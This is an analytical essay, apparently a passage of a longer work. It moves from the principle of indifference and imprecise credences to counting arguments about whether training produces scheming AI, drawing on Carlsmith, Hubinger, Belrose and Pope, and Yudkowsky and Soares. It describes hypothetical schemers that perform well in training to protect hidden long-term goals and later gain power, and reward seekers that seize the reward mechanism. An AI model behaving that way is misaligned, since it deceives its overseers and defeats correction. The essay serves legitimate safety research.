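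A detailed list of possibilities can also prevent learning, as with the colourings of the balls in an urn. Myrvold makes this objection to Pettigrew's argument in *Learning is a Risky Business* (2017). If we gave equal credence to every possible sequence of tosses of an unfamiliar coin, seeing nine heads in a row would leave our credence in a tenth head at 1/2. Myrvold argues that if we should be able to learn from experience, we have grounds to reject the extreme caution about accuracy in Pettigrew's argument.

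### Ignorance that doesn't add up

Norton thinks that restricting the principle of indifference can't solve the problem, because we can always ask what to believe when we don't know whether the restriction is satisfied. In his 2008 paper *Ignorance and Indifference*, and in a later summary, he agrees that we shouldn't prefer one possibility to another without a reason, but rejects the assumption that we must express this with probabilities.

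Norton describes complete ignorance with two invariances. First, our attitude shouldn't change when we describe the possibilities in more or less detail. Second, it shouldn't change when we replace a statement with its negation, since if we know nothing about A, we know nothing about not-A either. So every statement that could be true or false gets the same support, which Norton calls I.

For example, a collector displays two coins, and we have no idea how they came to be arranged. "One head" means that either the first coin shows heads and the second tails, or the reverse. In Norton's state of ignorance,

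support(one head) = support(heads, tails) = support(tails, heads) = I

No probability function has this property. If the value I were a probability, invariance under negation would make it 1/2. But the arrangements "heads, tails", "tails, heads" and "heads, heads" exclude one another, so their probabilities would add up to 3/2. Keynes got the same total for the colours of a book. Norton concludes that when the evidence is completely neutral, support doesn't add up the way probabilities do.

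Norton also uses the example of light of unknown wavelength, in units where wavelength multiplied by frequency equals 1. He gives the same support, I, to a wavelength above 1 and a wavelength below 1. The range above 1 is infinite, but that is no reason to give it more support, because a wavelength below 1 is the same thing as a frequency above 1, and the same reasoning would then favour a wavelength below 1.

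Many people will find it hard to accept that "one head" has no more support than "heads, tails", which is only one of the ways it can happen. Norton describes an alternative in which we say that "one head" has more support than "heads, tails" but refuse to compare "heads, tails" with "tails, heads". *Principles of Indifference* (Eva 2019) develops this approach. The paradoxes disappear because they need comparisons between possibilities that exclude each other.

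In *Are non-accidental regularities a cosmic coincidence?*, Filomeno argues that such neutrality is needlessly weak when we know all the possibilities. He considers the view that laws of nature only summarise what happens and don't make it happen. A toy universe with N moments, each in one of two states, has 2^N possible histories, almost all of them irregular. If N is large, fewer than one in a million could be written in a code even 20 binary digits shorter than the history itself. If we give each history equal credence, the regularity of our universe would be an astonishing coincidence on this view. On Norton's account, the numbers make no difference, because "the history is regular" and "the history is irregular" have the same support.

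Filomeno thinks equal credences are justified here because the view also implies that no underlying chances favour some histories over others. That is information about the universe, and someone who merely lacked evidence wouldn't have it. Myrvold's objection also applies, since if we gave every history equal credence, then even after a million regular moments we would have no reason to expect the next one to fit the pattern.

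### Using a set of probabilities

We can also keep the rules of probability but use more than one probability function. In an example from Adam Elga that Pettigrew quotes, a stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag, and we ask how confident we should be that the next object will be toothpaste. There is no obvious list of possibilities, and any precise number seems unjustified. On the imprecise view, our credence is the set of all probability functions that the evidence doesn't rule out. For the square, a set containing only the function uniform over side length and the one uniform over area gives probabilities of 1/2 and 1/4 that the side is under 1 foot. If we include every mixture of the two, we get every value from 1/4 to 1/2.

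Greaves explores the idea that we should have imprecise credences when the serious arguments on each side don't match, though she doesn't rule out that a single number would be adequate. Helping an old lady across the road could, through a long chain of accidents, lead to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century. But not helping her could do so through an exactly matching chain, so we should give the two possibilities equal credence. By contrast, giving away bednets to prevent malaria saves children's lives and also affects the size of the future population, and there are serious arguments both that the world has too many people and that it has too few. These arguments don't match, and no plausible rule requires a credence of 1/2 whenever the arguments on a question are inconclusive.

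The main cost is that a set wide enough to represent ignorance may remain wide after we get evidence. We can think of the set as a committee whose members each update by Bayes's theorem. Suppose the committee is considering a coin with an unknown bias, and each member starts out as if they had already seen a imaginary heads and b imaginary tails. After h heads in n real tosses, that member's probability of heads on the next toss is

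(a + h)/(a + b + n)

If a and b can be as large as we like, no amount of evidence narrows the range. After 90 heads in 100 tosses, a member who started with one imaginary head and a million imaginary tails still gives heads a probability of about 0.0001, while a member who started with a million imaginary heads and one imaginary tail gives it a probability of almost 1.

We can avoid this by limiting the imaginary tosses. If each member has two, split between heads and tails in any proportion, the range starts as 0 to 1 and narrows to between 0.88 and 0.90 after the 100 tosses. With 200 imaginary tosses each, it narrows only to between 0.30 and 0.97. So somebody has to decide how stubborn the committee can be, and our ignorance about the coin doesn't settle that.

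White raises a different problem in his 2010 paper, which also argues against imprecise ("mushy") credences. Suppose you have no idea whether some statement is true, and your credence in it covers the whole range from 0 to 1. A friend who knows the answer covers the markings on a fair coin, then writes the correct answer, "true" or "false", on the heads side and the other word on the tails side. You toss the coin and see "true". The coin has therefore landed heads if and only if the statement is true, so your credences in the two must now be equal. If a committee member's probability for the statement was x, their probability for heads goes from 1/2 to x. Your credence in heads then spreads from 1/2 to the whole range from 0 to 1, although you know the coin was fair and the word you saw seems to give you no evidence about how it landed.

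### The objection from bets

Another objection is that people who have to act can't avoid having a precise number. Suppose a ticket pays £1 if the square's side is under 1 foot. At every price between zero and £1, you must either buy the ticket or sell it. If you buy at low prices and sell at high ones, you switch at some price. If you switch at 40p, you seem to have a credence of 0.4.

The forum essay *Should you go with your best guess?* replies that degrees of belief are basic judgements about how plausible something is, not betting odds. This seems right, though incomplete. Someone forced to name a price for a bet might say 40p today and 30p tomorrow, without having learned anything or thinking that either answer was a mistake. The price shows what the person chose, which may be more definite than what they believe.

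The reply gives no rule for choosing, and Elga has argued that imprecise credences can lead to bad choices. Suppose someone offers you two bets on the same statement, one straight after the other. The first loses £10 if the statement is true and wins £15 if it is false. The second wins £15 if it is true and loses £10 if it is false. Accepting both guarantees a profit of £5. With a precise credence p, the first bet is worth taking if p is below 0.6 and the second if p is above 0.4, so you would never refuse both. But if your credence ranges from 0.2 to 0.8, each bet has a negative expected value at some probabilities in that range. If you accept a bet only when it is worth taking at every probability in the range, you will refuse both and miss the £5.

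You can avoid this loss by considering the bets together, since every member of the committee prefers taking both to taking neither. With imprecise credences, then, you need a rule for linking decisions over time to avoid refusing both bets. With a precise credence, judging each bet separately is enough.

### Estimating with little evidence

Suppose you must decide whether to buy the ticket on the square at a given price. White's defence of the principle of indifference doesn't give you a probability until you know which judgement of symmetry is true. You could try to find out how the square was made. If you can't, there may still be a single correct credence, but you have no way to identify it.

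Pettigrew's 2016 argument yields a probability only after you have chosen a finite list of possibilities. Ten equal ranges of side length lead to a probability of 1/2, and a hundred equal ranges of area lead to 1/4. On his later view, you can choose from a range of credences, depending on your attitude to risk, and then update them by Bayes's theorem. Two people with the same evidence can then rationally hold different credences.

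If you are completely ignorant in Norton's sense, you have no probability to use in calculating the ticket's expected value. To decide whether to buy it, you would need either relevant evidence or a decision rule that doesn't use probabilities, such as minimax. Under minimax, you would not buy the ticket at any price, because in the worst case you lose what you paid.

The imprecise view gives you a range to compare with the price. If your credence runs from 1/4 to 1/2, you should buy the ticket at 20p and refuse it at 60p, whether side length or area is uniform. At 35p the choice depends on which one is uniform, because the ticket is worth 50p on average if it is side length and 25p if it is area.

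## The argument that most goals lead to scheming

Nobody has a record of how often training gives powerful AI systems one goal rather than another, so people have tried to estimate the probability of a harmful goal by comparing how many possible goals are harmful with how many are not. The general argument is that only a few of the goals an AI system could have would be good for us, so the goal it ends up with will probably be bad for us.

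The claim that few goals are good is plausible. A system could aim to make as many paperclips, staples or tiny titanium cubes as possible, and a very powerful system with any of these aims would have uses for the land and energy that people need. *Counting Arguments and AI*, by Gyges, quotes a 2013 passage in which the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky considered a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) with a "randomly generated utility function", a random rule for how much it wants each outcome. He thought it would do nothing we regard as worthwhile, because a random rule is unlikely to favour a diverse civilisation whose members lead interesting lives.

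The words "randomly generated" turn a claim about how many goals are bad into a claim about probability. A related idea, the orthogonality thesis, concerns only what is possible. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who named it in 2012, held that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. One argument for it, on the LessWrong forum's page *Orthogonality thesis*, is that the space of possible minds is enormous. If it takes a million binary digits to specify a mind, there are 2^1,000,000 possible minds, and the claim that some mind has a certain property has that many chances to be true. This gives us some reason to think that a brilliant paperclip maker is possible, and just as much reason to think that a brilliant and kind mind is. It doesn't tell us which a company is likely to build.

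### Car parts

In his 2023 report *Scheming AIs*, Joe Carlsmith passes on a reply from the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel, who says one could equally argue that building a car must be very difficult because most arrangements of car parts aren't a car. Even if a car had only 20 parts, which had to go in a row in one particular order, there would be about 2.4 × 10^18 possible orders. But a mechanic doesn't pick an order at random, so this number has almost no bearing on whether the car gets built.

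Carlsmith concludes that the general argument leaves out our ability to select an AI's goals. Developers don't draw goals at random, so anyone who uses the argument has to explain why developers' selection methods won't be good enough to avoid goals that lead to scheming.

One possible explanation is that developers select AI systems by how they behave in training, and a schemer behaves well in training on purpose. A mechanic can find out whether the parts make a car by trying to drive it, but if a system that wants to help and a system that wants power later both get top scores in training, selecting for top scores doesn't separate them. Carlsmith's sharper version of the argument starts from this point.

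### Carlsmith's strict counting argument

Carlsmith compares several kinds of system that would all score well in training. His example is a system rewarded for collecting gold coins during an episode, which is roughly the period over which training pushes the system to do well.

- **A training saint** wants what the developers reward, which is gold coins in the episode.
- **A misgeneralised system** wants something else that nearly always comes with gold coins, and pursues it without trying to score well as such.
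- **A reward seeker** wants the reward itself.
- **A schemer** wants something that extends beyond the episode, such as paperclips over all time. It collects coins because it expects a good score to help it gain power later.

The argument then has four steps:

1. Systems that aren't schemers need fairly specific goals to score well. They must want coins, something closely tied to coins, or reward.
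2. Schemers can have almost any long-term goal, provided that scheming is a good way to pursue it.
3. In this sense, there are "more" high-scoring schemers than other high-scoring systems.
4. Other things equal, we should therefore expect SGD to select a schemer.

This avoids the simplest form of the car-parts reply, because it counts only systems that have already passed the selection for high scores.

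The first step may understate how many goals can lead to good scores without scheming. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give an example in the online resources for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, on a page about unintended goals. If we train an AI to paint a barn red, it might come to prefer smooth arm movements, approving looks from its owner, or bright colours. An AI with any of these unintended preferences could paint the barn without scheming. Each such preference adds to the group that Carlsmith compares with the schemers.

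An asymmetry still favours the first step. A preference for bright colours earns good scores only when the task rewards bright colours, so developers can rule it out by also asking for a grey barn. A schemer would work out that grey paint now earns the reward, whatever its long-term goal. Varied training therefore removes many of the unintended goals that don't involve scheming, but may leave schemers in place.

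The second step depends on whether scheming would help a system achieve its goal. In the most common story, a system behaves well so that training won't change its goal. This works only if good behaviour protects the goal, the system has a reasonable chance of gaining power later, and it cares enough about what happens then. Carlsmith also considers systems that would scheme even if training might change their goals, for example because they value their own survival or want AI systems in general to have power. But these goals are fairly specific, so a story that relies on them can count fewer goals that lead to scheming.

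Even if the argument succeeded, the probability of a schemer would differ from the probability of a bad goal, because the other three kinds of system also include some we wouldn't want, such as a reward seeker that takes control of the machine that issues rewards.

### Earlier versions

Carlsmith credits earlier statements of the argument to Evan Hubinger and Mark Xu. Hubinger's talk, published as *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (Hubinger 2022), uses an analogy from Buck Shlegeris. Suppose God wants people to follow the Bible, and three people follow it perfectly. Jesus Christ follows it because he wants exactly what God wants, and Martin Luther because he wants to do whatever the Bible says. Blaise Pascal would rather do something else, perhaps mathematics, but he obeys because he doesn't want to go to hell.

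Hubinger then counted how many people of each kind there could be. He thought there was essentially one possible Christ, because there is only one way to want exactly what God wants. There are several possible Luthers, because a Luther could want to follow different copies or descriptions of the Bible. There are a huge number of possible Pascals, because a Pascal can care about anything, as long as he cares about the long term and expects punishment for disobedience.

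This count was only part of Hubinger's case. He used it to estimate how much information it takes to specify each kind of system, assuming that training ends up with the simplest solution whatever route it takes. For the case where the route does matter, he compared the steps by which training might arrive at each kind.

Carlsmith quotes a related argument that Xu made in 2020. Xu claimed that a powerful system will pursue many things, most of them as means to something else, and inferred that for any given objective, most of the systems that pursue it do so as a means.

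This inference is too quick. Even if most pursuits overall are means, most pursuits of a particular objective may not be. Suppose 100 systems each pursue ten things, and each wants only one of its ten for its own sake. Then 900 of the 1,000 pursuits are means. But all 100 systems might pursue money as a means, while the only system that collects stamps does it for its own sake. Xu's argument applies to good scores in training if, like money, they are useful for many different goals. Whether they are depends on whether scheming is an effective way to achieve those goals, which is also the condition in Carlsmith's second step.

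### The hidden premise

To get from "more schemers" to "probably a schemer", we have to assume something about how training chooses. Suppose we have a list of all the individual models that would score well, where a model is one particular trained system. The probability that training produces a schemer is the number of schemers on the list times their average probability. The same holds for the other models, so

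odds of a schemer = (N_S/N_O) × (p_S/p_O)

where N_S and N_O are the numbers of schemers and of other models, and p_S and p_O are the average probabilities that training gives to one model of each kind.

Counting gives only the first ratio. The strict argument assumes that the second is about 1, or at least not small enough to cancel the first. It treats training as a uniform draw over individual models. The size of N_S also depends on how finely we divide the list. If we split every schemer into two slightly different ones, N_S doubles and p_S halves, so the odds don't change. But someone who keeps p_S/p_O at 1 after the split will conclude that schemers have become twice as likely relative to the others.

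Carlsmith presents the strict argument but doesn't rely on it, because he isn't sure how to justify this premise. He considers two possible justifications, which match the two readings van Fraassen found in Daniel Bernoulli's calculation about the planets.

We could read the premise as the factual hypothesis that all the models on the list earn the same reward and that SGD's inductive bias favors none of them. Carlsmith doubts that this is a good approximation, because schemers differ from other models in ways that could affect which model SGD selects. For example, a schemer has to do extra reasoning to work out why it should behave well and to check for chances to stop.

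Hubinger's talk includes an example from the researcher Ajeya Cotra that shows how wrong such a hypothesis can be. Suppose we train a network to separate blue shapes of one form from red shapes of another. It can use either colour or form, since both rules fit the training data perfectly. We then test it on the same shapes with the colours swapped to see which rule it learned. If training favoured neither rule, about half of all networks would go by colour, but Hubinger says they always go by colour.

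We could instead read the premise as a statement of ignorance. SGD may favour some models over others, but we don't know which, so we treat each as equally likely to be favoured. The probabilities then depend again on how we list the options. If we list individual models, schemers get nearly all of the probability. If we list Carlsmith's four kinds of model, schemers get 1/4, and if we list only "schemer" and "not a schemer", they get 1/2. Carlsmith is tempted to move towards equal probabilities for kinds. Similarly, if we were guessing which cuisine a person chose without knowing their tastes, we might give each cuisine the same probability, however many restaurants serve it.

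He gives more weight to a looser argument that scheming is a serious possibility because there are many ways to become a schemer. This argument doesn't give a specific probability. Overall, he estimates a probability of about 25 per cent that standard training methods would produce a schemer, if the system is somewhat better than humans, has coherent goals and understands its situation. The probability would be close to 100 per cent if schemers vastly outnumbered other possible models and training were equally likely to pick any of them.

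### A worked example with weights

Carlsmith mentions in a footnote that the set of possible goals isn't well defined and seems to be infinite. "More goals" then has to mean "a larger set of goals according to some measure". A simple model of goals shows how much the comparison depends on which measure is used.

Suppose an AI's goal consists of n weights that add up to 1, where each weight is the importance the AI gives to one item on a list that includes human welfare. Suppose also that training draws the weights uniformly from all possible combinations. What is the probability that welfare gets a weight of at least 1/2?

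With two items, the weight on welfare is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so the probability that it is at least half is 1/2. With three, the possible combinations of weights form a triangle. The combinations that give welfare at least half the weight form a smaller triangle at one corner, with sides half as long and a quarter of the area, so the probability is 1/4.

The same reasoning works for longer lists. We set aside a weight of 1/2 for welfare and divide the remaining 1/2 among all n items in any way we like. The combinations we can reach form a half-size copy of the whole set. Since the last weight is whatever remains after the others, the set has n − 1 dimensions, and halving all its lengths multiplies its size by

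(1/2)^(n−1)

For a list of 11 items, welfare and ten others, this is (1/2)^10, or 1/1024. Most goals on this list are bad, and a uniform draw almost certainly produces a bad one.

But we could also divide welfare into ten kinds, such as health, friendship and freedom, and put everything else under a single item, which again makes a list of 11. Welfare now gets less than half in total only if "everything else" gets more than half, which has a probability of 1/1024. The probability that welfare gets at least half is therefore 1023/1024, even though nothing about the AI or its training has changed.

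| Items on the list | What we require of a good goal | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Welfare and one other thing | At least 1/2 for welfare | 1/2 |
| Welfare and ten other things | At least 1/2 for welfare | 1/1024 |
| Ten kinds of welfare and one other thing | At least 1/2 for welfare in total | 1023/1024 |
| Ten kinds of welfare and ten other things | At least 1/2 for welfare in total | 1/2 |
| Ten kinds of welfare and one other thing | At least 1/20 for each kind | 1/1024 |

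We can't show that the second row is the realistic one by counting the things in the universe other than human welfare, because we can also divide welfare as finely as we like, for instance by person and by day. The prediction also depends on how training distributes the weights, which we can't learn from the number of things in the universe.

The last row gives a better defence of the claim that good goals are rare. Perhaps a good future needs every kind of welfare, so that a world with health but no freedom or friendship would be terrible. If each of the ten kinds needs a weight of at least 1/20, these minimums add up to 1/2, and the good goals again form a half-size copy of the whole set. This is close to Yudkowsky's reason for thinking that a random utility function would lead to nothing worthwhile. On this defence, the rarity of good goals depends on what a good future requires and not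 just on how we divide the list. However, the defence still assumes that goals are drawn uniformly from the set. If training tended to give the ten kinds similar weights, because people usually care about them together, then good goals could be common in practice even though they are rare in the set.

The probability of a good goal also depends on the standard for one. With welfare and ten other things, the probability that welfare gets at least 1/10 of the total is 0.9^10, or about 0.35, which is hundreds of times greater than the 1/1024 probability that it gets at least half.

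Changing the variable can also change the answer, even if the list and the standard stay fixed. Suppose we describe each goal by the square roots of its weights. The squares of these numbers add up to 1, so each goal corresponds to a point on part of a sphere. If we draw uniformly from that surface instead, the probability that welfare gets at least half of the weight is about 0.010, around ten times the earlier figure.

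### How much selection it takes

Carlsmith uses another calculation to show that a very large ratio may matter little. If there were 2^100 (more than 10^30) schemer-like goals for every other goal that scores well, a uniform draw would almost always produce a schemer. But if each step of SGD can halve the set of remaining goals, and training favours the rarer kind, 100 steps are enough to cancel the schemer-like goals' numerical advantage.

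In terms of odds, suppose each step multiplies the odds of a schemer by a factor r. After k steps, the odds are

2^100 × r^k

With r = 1/2 and k = 100, the odds are even. After ten more steps, they are 1024 to 1 against a schemer. Carlsmith made up the figure of 2^100, but he reports a friend's informal estimate that training a model with over a trillion parameters might take more than a million steps. With that many steps, even a much weaker preference could be enough. If r = 0.99, the odds become even after about 6,900 steps.

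This calculation depends on r being less than 1. If schemers and other systems do equally well at every step, then r = 1, and the odds are still 2^100 to 1 after a million steps. If schemers do slightly better, the odds of scheming rise. So the example shows that training could overcome a large initial ratio, but not that it will.

Carlsmith gives two reasons why training might work against schemers. A system that doesn't yet understand that it is in training has no reason to scheme, so training penalises long-term goals whenever they lead it to give up reward. Once it does understand, the extra reasoning needed for scheming may use time and computation that other systems could spend on the task. He admits that the amount might be too small to make a difference.

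Halving the options is also a simplification, because SGD changes one network in small steps rather than eliminating half of a list of goals. If that network becomes a schemer early and then behaves well for strategic reasons, later steps might do little to change its goal. SGD would then have far fewer than a million chances to select against scheming in a million steps.

### The argument in 2025 and 2026

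Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that building a superintelligence with anything like current methods would kill everyone. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) quotes their claim that a mature AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own". Gyges reads this as a counting argument and thinks the phrase makes sense only as a comparison of the sizes of two sets.

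That reading is too narrow. In *Orthogonality*, another page of the book's online resources, Yudkowsky and Soares say that the orthogonality thesis implies nothing about how easy it is to give an AI one goal rather than another, and that any training method makes some preferences easier to instil than others. Their pessimism rests on their argument, in a chapter of the book, that gradient descent favours complex, weird and unintended preferences. If this claim about inductive bias is true, good goals could be very improbable however we count them.

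But they also appeal to what most goals are like. In *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, they point out that many different goals could lead an AI to play a friendly character, and that "most possible goals related to role-playing" would not have good or even survivable results if an AI pursued them hard. In *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, they expect a superintelligence to leave no room for other forms of life, partly because most possible minds don't value such variety. We can't use either statement to predict what an AI will do without knowing whether training favours the exceptions. Their claim about gradient descent would settle that, so the argument depends on that claim, and the remarks about most goals and most minds add little.

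Counting possible goals can also favour an outcome other than scheming. The *AI Goals Forecast*, which accompanies AI 2027's scenario about the near future of AI, considers whether a system might end up pursuing proxies, things that merely go along with success in training. One reason it gives is that many possible proxies would lead to high reward. Carlsmith's first step treats non-schemers' goals as few and specific, while the forecast emphasises how many there are. Without a common measure for proxies and long-term goals, we can't tell from either observation which group is larger.

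Gyges compares the argument from the size of mind space to a creationist argument about proteins. Creationists calculate that hardly any sequences of amino acids form working proteins, and conclude that evolution could never have found one. They overlook that evolution proceeds in small steps, keeps what works, and often finds new proteins close to old ones. Gyges argues that developers likewise start from human writing and existing systems. Drawing a network's parameters at random would almost always produce a system that outputs noise and is neither kind nor hostile.

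This objection is strong against the general argument but weaker against Carlsmith's version, which concerns only systems that already perform well. To answer that version, we would need evidence that starting from human data favours some high-scoring goals over others. It may well do so, but human writing describes deception and ambition as well as kindness.

Barnett and colleagues respond to the passage about role-playing with an example from the office. If a colleague brings in homemade cookies, many goals could explain it, including poisoning everyone. One could even say that most possible goals related to sharing cookies aren't generous. But without specific evidence of a plot to poison people, we shouldn't take the idea seriously.

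The example shows that the number of conceivable motives is a poor guide to their probability. We trust the colleague because we know from experience that people who share cookies very rarely poison them. We have no comparable experience of systems far more capable than ourselves, though Barnett and colleagues point to the millions of people who use AI systems every day without finding such plots. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that developers trained these systems until they acted friendly, so friendly behaviour is about equally probable whatever goals the systems have. If that is right, the likelihood ratio is close to 1, and the behaviour is little evidence about the goal. But it doesn't follow that the goal is probably bad, since a likelihood ratio of 1 leaves the prior unchanged.

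Barnett and colleagues also question the comparison with evolution that Yudkowsky and Soares use to support their view of gradient descent. The comparison is that evolution shaped people to reproduce, yet they invented contraception. Natural selection can change a brain only through the genome, which contains none of what an animal learns during its life, whereas gradient descent adjusts every one of the network's parameters directly. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent* makes a similar reply, comparing training to a breeder's choices instead of natural selection.

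Finer control makes it easier to get the behaviour that developers reward, but it doesn't by itself determine which of several goals produces that behaviour. Barnett and colleagues think training will usually instil the matching goals too, as upbringing does in people. Someone who grows up where everyone condemns lending money at interest will very probably come to condemn it sincerely. If networks learn values in the same way, training favours models that hold the rewarded values over models that feign them strategically, and a uniform distribution over high-scoring models would greatly overstate the probability of a schemer.

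## Counting functions, programs or network parameters

A uniform distribution over high-scoring models has consequences for ordinary networks, and we can check some of them. A network overfits if it fits its training examples but does badly on new ones, and it generalises if it does well on both. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, copy the steps of the strict counting argument to reach a false conclusion about overfitting:

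1. A network has to compute a fairly specific function to do well on new examples.
2. A network that overfits can do almost anything on new examples.
3. In this sense, there are "more" networks that overfit than networks that generalise.
4. Other things equal, we should therefore expect SGD to select a network that overfits.

A function here is a table with an output for every possible input. Before deep learning, many people accepted that networks with more parameters than training examples would predict new data poorly. Belrose and Pope cite a popular 2006 textbook's point that infinitely many polynomials of high enough order pass through any given set of points, and almost all of them are terrible at predicting further points.

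The main example is an experiment by Caballero and colleagues, in which a network learned to add numbers of up to four digits from 992 training problems. Networks trained on this task do generalise to new problems, which would be extremely unlikely if all the functions that fit the training answers were equally probable. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums, so there are 19,999^100,000,000 functions, of which 19,999^(100,000,000 − 992) agree with all the training answers. If these were equally probable, each of the 19,999 sums would be equally likely as the answer to a new problem. The expected accuracy on new problems would then be 0.005 per cent, and the probability of getting at least half right would be less than 1 in 10^184,000,000.

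The prediction fails because a uniform distribution over functions makes learning impossible, as a uniform distribution over colourings did for the balls in Keynes's urn. However many sums the network gets right, the probability that it gets the next one right stays the same.

The parody also implies that larger networks should generalise worse, because they can compute more functions. Belrose and Pope report that wider networks usually generalise better than narrow ones, and never worse, if developers adjust the starting values and step size to the width.

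### Bad networks close to good ones

Networks can compute functions that overfit, so an inability to compute them doesn't explain these results. Tom Goldstein and colleagues showed this by training networks to do well on the training examples and badly on a separate set of examples. These "poisoned" networks fitted the training data almost perfectly, but got less than 53 per cent right on a third set, where guessing would get 50 per cent. Networks trained with ordinary SGD got 98.5 per cent right on the same task. The poisoned networks were usually close to the ordinary ones in parameter space, which has one dimension for each parameter.

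SGD could therefore easily reach bad solutions, but it doesn't, so either the training procedure or the network's design must favour functions that generalise. This means we can't infer that SGD will probably overfit from the fact that more functions overfit, or that it will probably produce a schemer from the claim that more functions are schemers.

Belrose and Pope also put the probability that scheming arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 per cent or less. The parody doesn't support a figure that low, because refuting an argument for a high probability doesn't show that the probability is low. Carlsmith, who hadn't relied on the strict argument, replied that their essay leaves out other arguments for scheming. Belrose and Pope also write that deep learning is "strongly biased toward networks that generalize the way humans want". One commenter objected that the bias almost certainly has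 nothing to do with what humans want. Developers have become fairly good at predicting how networks will generalise, and when a network generalises wrongly, they change the data and try again.

Overfitting is also easier to detect than scheming. A network that overfits does badly on new examples of the same kind, but a schemer would do well on them.

### Counting programs instead of functions

In the comments on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Hubinger replies that the parody is wrong to count functions. Suppose the training data are points on a straight line. Only one straight line passes through them, while countless other functions fit the points and differ from the line elsewhere. But a huge number of programs compute the line, because we can take the shortest one and add comments or other text that doesn't change what it does.

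Suppose, for example, that a program is a string of 10 bits, so there are 1,024 programs. If a program starts with 000, the machine computes a simple function that fits the training data and ignores the other 7 bits, so 2^7 = 128 programs compute that function. If a program starts with 001, the machine reproduces the training answers and uses the next 6 bits to choose one of 64 ways of answering everything else. Each of these 64 memorising functions takes 9 bits to specify, which leaves one bit free, so 2 programs compute it.

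| What we count | Simple function | Memorising functions | Odds of memorising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functions | 1 | 64 | 64 to 1 |
| Programs | 128 | 64 × 2 = 128 | Even |

More generally, if the first k bits of an n-bit program determine the function, then 2^(n−k) of the 2^n programs compute it. Equal probability for every program therefore gives the function a probability of 2^−k. If N memorising functions each need m bits and the simple function needs k, the odds of memorising are

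N × 2^(k−m)

which is 64 × 2^(3−9) = 1 in the example.

The example overstates the number of memorising programs, because it doesn't require them to store the training answers. If storing the answers took 4 bits, only 3 bits would be left for choosing what to do on other inputs, so there would be 8 memorising programs and the odds would be 16 to 1 in favour of the simple function. Each additional bit of stored answers halves the number of memorising programs. In the addition experiment, the 992 answers would take about 14,000 bits, while a program that adds two numbers can be much shorter. So if we count programs, we should expect the network to generalise, as it does.

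Supporters of Belrose and Pope doubted that Hubinger had been counting programs all along. In his talk, he had counted essentially one "Christ" model, which makes sense for functions but not for parameter settings. Exchanging two units in the same layer of a network, together with their connections, changes the parameters but not the function, and a layer of 100 units can be ordered in about 10^158 ways. Hubinger answered that the talk had informally presented an argument about programs or parameters. Both sides now agree that counting functions doesn't predict what SGD will find.

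### The Solomonoff prior

In 1964, Ray Solomonoff extended the idea to programs of any length. His prior uses a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can imitate any other given the right instructions. Suppose we toss a fair coin to choose each bit that the machine reads, until it has read a complete program. A particular program of k bits then has probability 2^−k. The prior probability of an output is the total probability of the programs that produce it.

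Outputs that short programs can produce are therefore much more probable than others. A short program can print a million zeros, but a typical sequence of a million random bits has no program much shorter than itself. To make predictions, we discard the programs whose output doesn't match what we have seen and rescale the probabilities of the rest. Nobody can do this exactly, because some programs run forever and no general method can identify all of them.

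Hubinger and Belrose disagree about whether the Solomonoff prior is an application of the principle of indifference. Hubinger thinks it is, because each bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the preference for short programs follows from this. Belrose replies that giving exponentially more weight to shorter programs is a substantive assumption about what is likely. Hubinger is right that the preference follows, but we still have to choose to be indifferent over the bits that a particular machine reads, just as we had to choose between edge length and volume in the cube factory.

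The probabilities depend on the choice of machine. In the 10-bit example, another machine could compute one of the memorising functions whenever a program starts with 000, and need 9 bits for the function we called simple. Such differences between universal machines are limited. If one machine needs c bits of instructions to imitate another, a program for the second machine becomes at most c bits longer on the first, and its probability falls by a factor of at most 2^c. That limit can still be enormous, about 10^301 if c is 1,000.

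People often ignore the constant because enough data will eliminate the programs that give wrong answers, after which both machines make nearly the same predictions. But training data can't eliminate a schemer that gives all the right answers, so a comparison between schemers and other systems may still depend on the choice of machine. Carlsmith says it isn't clear to him whether such constants matter when we compare schemers with other models.

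### Whether counting and simplicity are the same argument

Some people expect training to produce schemers because schemers can have simple goals, rather than because there are many possible schemers. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, so SGD could give it a very simple one, whereas other systems need goals that fit what the developers reward.

In a later comment on Belrose and Pope's essay, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that the simplicity argument is another form of the counting argument. Statements such as "The goal is aardvark" and "The goal is abacus" far outnumber "The goal is helpfulness". "The goal is" is also shorter than "The goal is helpfulness", and the machine can read whatever random bits come next as the goal. Similarly, in the 10-bit example, each memorising function takes 9 bits, but "memorise, then do anything" takes only 3, the same as the simple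 function.

Byrnes concludes that counting programs can predict both generalisation and scheming. A program that memorises needs a long table of answers, but a schemer doesn't, because it works out which answers will win approval, whatever its goal is.

His equivalence holds for any fixed way of writing programs, but it doesn't tell us that schemers have more weight. Suppose it takes b bits to specify a helpful goal and a extra bits to specify the reasoning that scheming requires, and that a fraction f of random goals would lead a system to scheme. If the programs are otherwise the same length, the odds of a schemer are

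f × 2^(b−a)

With f = 1 and b = 30, the odds are about 1,000 to 1 in favour of a schemer if a = 20, and about 1,000 to 1 against if a = 40. These values are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. Byrnes in effect assumes that a is small, since he is considering systems that can already plan and deceive.

Carlsmith prefers to keep the two arguments separate. If everyone in a town is equally likely to be the murderer, "the murderer is a man" is more probable than "the murderer is a man with brown hair and a dog" only because it covers more people. Similarly, "SGD selects a schemer" might be probable because it covers many models, even if each of them uses a complicated algorithm.

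He also estimates how many parameters a simpler goal could save. Suppose a network with a trillion parameters uses at most 1 per cent of them to represent 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty. Each concept then takes up at most about a million parameters, or one millionth of the network. This overstates the saving, because a schemer also has to understand honesty to imitate it. The saving comes only from the parameters needed to turn a concept that the network already has into a goal. If there are 2^50 concepts to choose from, 50 bits are enough to label any of them. At one parameter per bit, a simpler goal saves at most about 50 parameters, or one part in 20 billion.

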